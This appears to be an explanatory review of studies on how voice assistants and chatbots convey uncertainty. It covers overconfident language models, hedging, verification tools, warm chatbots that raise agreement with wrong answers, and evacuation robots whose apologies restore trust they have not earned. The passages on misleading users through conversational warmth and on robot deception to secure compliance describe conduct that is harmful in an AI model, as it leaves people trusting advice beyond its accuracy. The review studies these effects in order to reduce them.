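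Some listeners heard a less certain version of the forecast. The voice used words such as "might", paused briefly before numbers, and said the important words more slowly and slightly lower. The most uncertain version in the second experiment also had the intonation of a question. None of this measurably changed listeners' decisions, confidence or trust. The changes may have been too subtle. In a pilot study, 55% of people didn't rank a voice any differently when its pitch changed by 10%. When the researchers pooled speech, text and charts in the second experiment, however, vaguer forecasts went with more cautious decisions.

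The second paper, *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), repeated the task with 218 people and six synthetic voices. Listeners and readers also saw a chart without a temperature scale, so they had to get the numbers from the words. Listeners made fewer rational decisions than the others, erring towards both too much risk and too much caution. They were also more confident than readers, rating their chance of having chosen correctly at 85.5% on average, compared with 82.4%. This time they didn't trust the forecasts significantly more (6.7 out of 10, against 6.3 for text and 6.1 for charts). The decision result needs some caution because its test statistic, 30.1, is identical to the one reported in the first paper, which could be a copying error.

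All six voices spoke in the same hesitant style, so this experiment compared voices, not degrees of hesitancy. In the first paper, listeners heard one style throughout, so they couldn't tell from the tone which nights' forecasts were less certain. The uncertainty was also about the weather, not the chance that the forecaster was wrong. These experiments suggest that sounding hesitant throughout does little, but they don't show whether it would help to sound hesitant only when the advice is less reliable.

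### Does the system know when it is wrong?

To express doubt when it is warranted, a system needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. The simplest method is to ask the model, but language models tend to overestimate the accuracy of their own answers.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six openly available models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. They presented the same answer as either the model's or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the confidence measure.

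Much of the gap between a language model's confidence and its accuracy comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the models tested, this training slightly improved accuracy but widened the average gap by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added nearly three more. These models are smaller and older than those behind current voice assistants, so the exact figures may not carry over.

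A voice whose tone was based on these confidence estimates would sound too sure of itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues partly solve this by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for a confidence estimate. A voice system could do this silently before it speaks, which would add a short delay.

Developers can also correct overconfidence if it is consistent. If answers with a confidence estimate of 95% are right only 80% of the time, developers can set the voice to express 80% confidence in them. This kind of correction will not help if the estimates are as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Developers should therefore check whether the estimates distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the kinds of questions that users will ask.

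*MetaFaith* (2025) includes a sample instruction for a model to use fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only when they match its actual confidence. A developer could give a voice model the same instruction, but it would work only as well as the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct.

### Hedges and numbers

A system can also express its uncertainty in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. But lower reliance doesn't necessarily bring trust closer to accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. We would expect the same result if hedging merely made a voice sound less trustworthy.

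Hedges are also vague. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean that the speaker is 30% sure or 70% sure. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to take a second sleeping pill.

Numerical confidence scores avoid this ambiguity, and some evidence suggests that people use them selectively. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, which is what we want if the scores are accurate. The paper also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people thought it was correct, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. People may therefore learn to discount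 inflated scores, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

Spoken numbers are harder to use. The forecasts in *Voicing Uncertainty* lasted about 30 seconds and included a likely temperature and two ranges. Listeners played them only once in 69% of trials, and 12 people said they had written the numbers down. A single figure, such as "I'm about 60% sure", would be much easier to remember, but it would sound more precise than most models' estimates are.

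### Adding a screen

Showing the answer as text might make its faults easier to find. Anderl and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 1,222 people rated the credibility of information on general topics, which came from a voice assistant, a text-based chatbot or an online encyclopedia. Half of the information was accurate, and the other half contained factual errors or contradicted itself.

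In both experiments, listeners were worse than encyclopedia readers at telling accurate from inaccurate information. Chatbot readers were also worse, but significantly so only in the second experiment. A transcript in a chat window may therefore help less than the same words on an ordinary page. Familiar brand names such as Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference.

These experiments didn't test speech and text together. Cohn's participants both heard and read the answers, and still gave them slightly higher accuracy ratings than people who only read them did, so showing the text evidently doesn't cancel the effect of the voice.

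Showing evidence on the screen may be better than repeating the answer there. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts. Some helped most when the assistant's judgement was right but also did the most harm when it was wrong. Only showing the evidence and search results without the assistant's judgement helped when the assistant was right without doing harm when it was wrong. With this help, people were 71.3% accurate when the assistant was right, significantly better than without help. When it was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% against 61.5%). The assistant had at most moderate confidence in these cases, so the benefit might be different for high-confidence answers.

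Showing evidence on a screen helps only if the evidence is good and people look at it. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. A screen is also little use to drivers or blind people.

### Getting people to check

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a checking tool could counteract a chatbot's persuasive style. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a sample question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

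People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to see the chatbot as a machine incapable of subjective judgement.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study that compared four groups. One had no checking tool, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The other two had a button for checking the information, which one group could ignore and the other had to press before continuing. The icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who could ignore it pressed it.

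People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start. Requiring everyone to check avoids that problem. The bigger problem is that every answer in the experiment was false, so a tool that made people suspicious of everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them find errors. The experiment therefore shows that checking can reduce belief in false health claims, but not that it brings trust closer to the system's accuracy.

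In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. The chatbot's tone was neutral for some people, while for others it used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

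When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the neutral one (p = 0.030), which is the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise. Warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right, though that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). In both cases it roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Making a chatbot colder would therefore probably reduce agreement with right answers about as much as with wrong ones.

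Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answers and its warmth had no detectable effect on checking. People who trusted chatbots more checked websites less. Participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this also led them to reject right answers.

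Visiting ordinary websites didn't improve accuracy either, but people who consulted another AI source did better. The researchers deliberately chose questions for which search results were misleading, so web searches would probably help more with everyday questions. People who consulted a second AI may have differed from the others in ways that made them more accurate.

Both experiments used text. Checking a spoken answer usually means picking up a phone or finding a screen, so people might check even less often. A voice assistant could instead ask questions that prompt them to think, but the type of question seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts on people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People missed errors most often when the prompts posed "what if" questions and least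 often when they asked about the AI's assumptions. The difference was modest but significant.

Prompts like these take time and effort, and *Is That Clear?* notes that people rate them less favourably even when they reduce overreliance. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction may therefore remove prompts that protect its users.

### Explanations and apologies

An explanation helps if it gives the listener something to correct, as a stated reason could have done in the call about the collapsed man. A general argument may only make the answer more convincing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding by Schemmer and colleagues that explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more incorrect ones. *Is That Clear?* reports that explanations can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Those questions might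 have exposed a mistake.

Apologies look worse by the same test. In the evacuation simulations, apologies and promises designed to repair trust restored people's trust in a robot that had got lost, without improving its directions. Designers shouldn't use such messages to restore trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it. Wagner argues that it is generally unethical for evacuation robots to use deception or exaggeration to get people to comply, and promising better guidance from a robot with the same faulty map comes close to this.

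Admitting a fault could help if the robot says what the fault affects. "My map is out of date, so follow the exit signs" gives people a reason to ignore the robot and something else to do. But in the only evidence from a real building, all five people who heard that the robot had broken down still followed it. They heard this before the alarm, though, and the announcement didn't tell them what to do in a fire. Apologies worked much better when people heard them while deciding what to do, so a warning might also work better then.

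### When there is no time to check

Someone in a smoky corridor can't compare sources or consult a second AI, and their only alternative to the system's advice may be a guess. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people's trust in the assistant started high and fell as they used it, although the researchers had expected it to start low and grow. In an emergency, the first piece of advice may be the only one, which would leave no chance to learn from experience.

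Practice drills could give people some experience, but a robot that performs perfectly in every drill might lead them to trust it too much, as happened with the cat-feeding robot after three good weeks.

Giving a short reason that the listener can correct would still work in an emergency, as would staying silent or handing over to a human when the system isn't sure enough. How sure it needs to be depends on how well people would do without it. Suppose 90% of people would get out safely by themselves. A robot should send them another way only if that route is safe more than 90% of the time. If the robot is overconfident, and routes it rates as 95% safe are really 80% safe, it will redirect people when it should stay quiet, and more people will be hurt than if the building had no robot.

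Developers therefore have to do most of the work before deployment, by measuring how often the system is right in realistic conditions, including blocked exits and callers who give misleading answers, and comparing this with how well people do without it. Wagner proposes that nobody should use an evacuation robot until its developer has shown that it will do no harm, and he rejects the argument that an untested robot is better than nothing. He also expects these robots to need annual testing, since one with an old map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

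Wagner also wants the robots to give short instructions and avoid long explanations. Together with the commanding manner he recommends, this would save lives if the directions were good, but it would make bad directions more dangerous. An authoritative manner doesn't help people tell good directions from bad ones, so the advice is safe only if the developer has met the first condition.

### The missing experiment

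No published trial appears to have matched a voice's tone to the actual probability that its answer was wrong and then recorded what listeners chose to do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied text instead, and assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording at random, whether or not the answer contained an error. This isolates the effect of the wording, but readers couldn't have used the wording to find the errors.

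A trial of the remedy would need at least three groups, all hearing the same answers from a working system. The first would hear every answer in a steady voice. The second would hear an unsure tone on the answers most likely to be wrong, according to an estimate the researchers had already checked against the system's actual mistakes. The third would hear an unsure tone on the same number of answers, chosen at random. Listeners would have to decide whether to act on each answer, with money at stake, and the researchers would record those decisions separately for right and wrong answers.

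Comparing the two groups that heard an unsure tone would show whether where the tone was placed helped or whether people had just become more cautious. If listeners behaved as in the invented example and each heard 20 answers, a trial with 100 people per group would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the difference between those two groups, assuming that their choices were independent. A real trial would need more people because some listeners are much more trusting than others.
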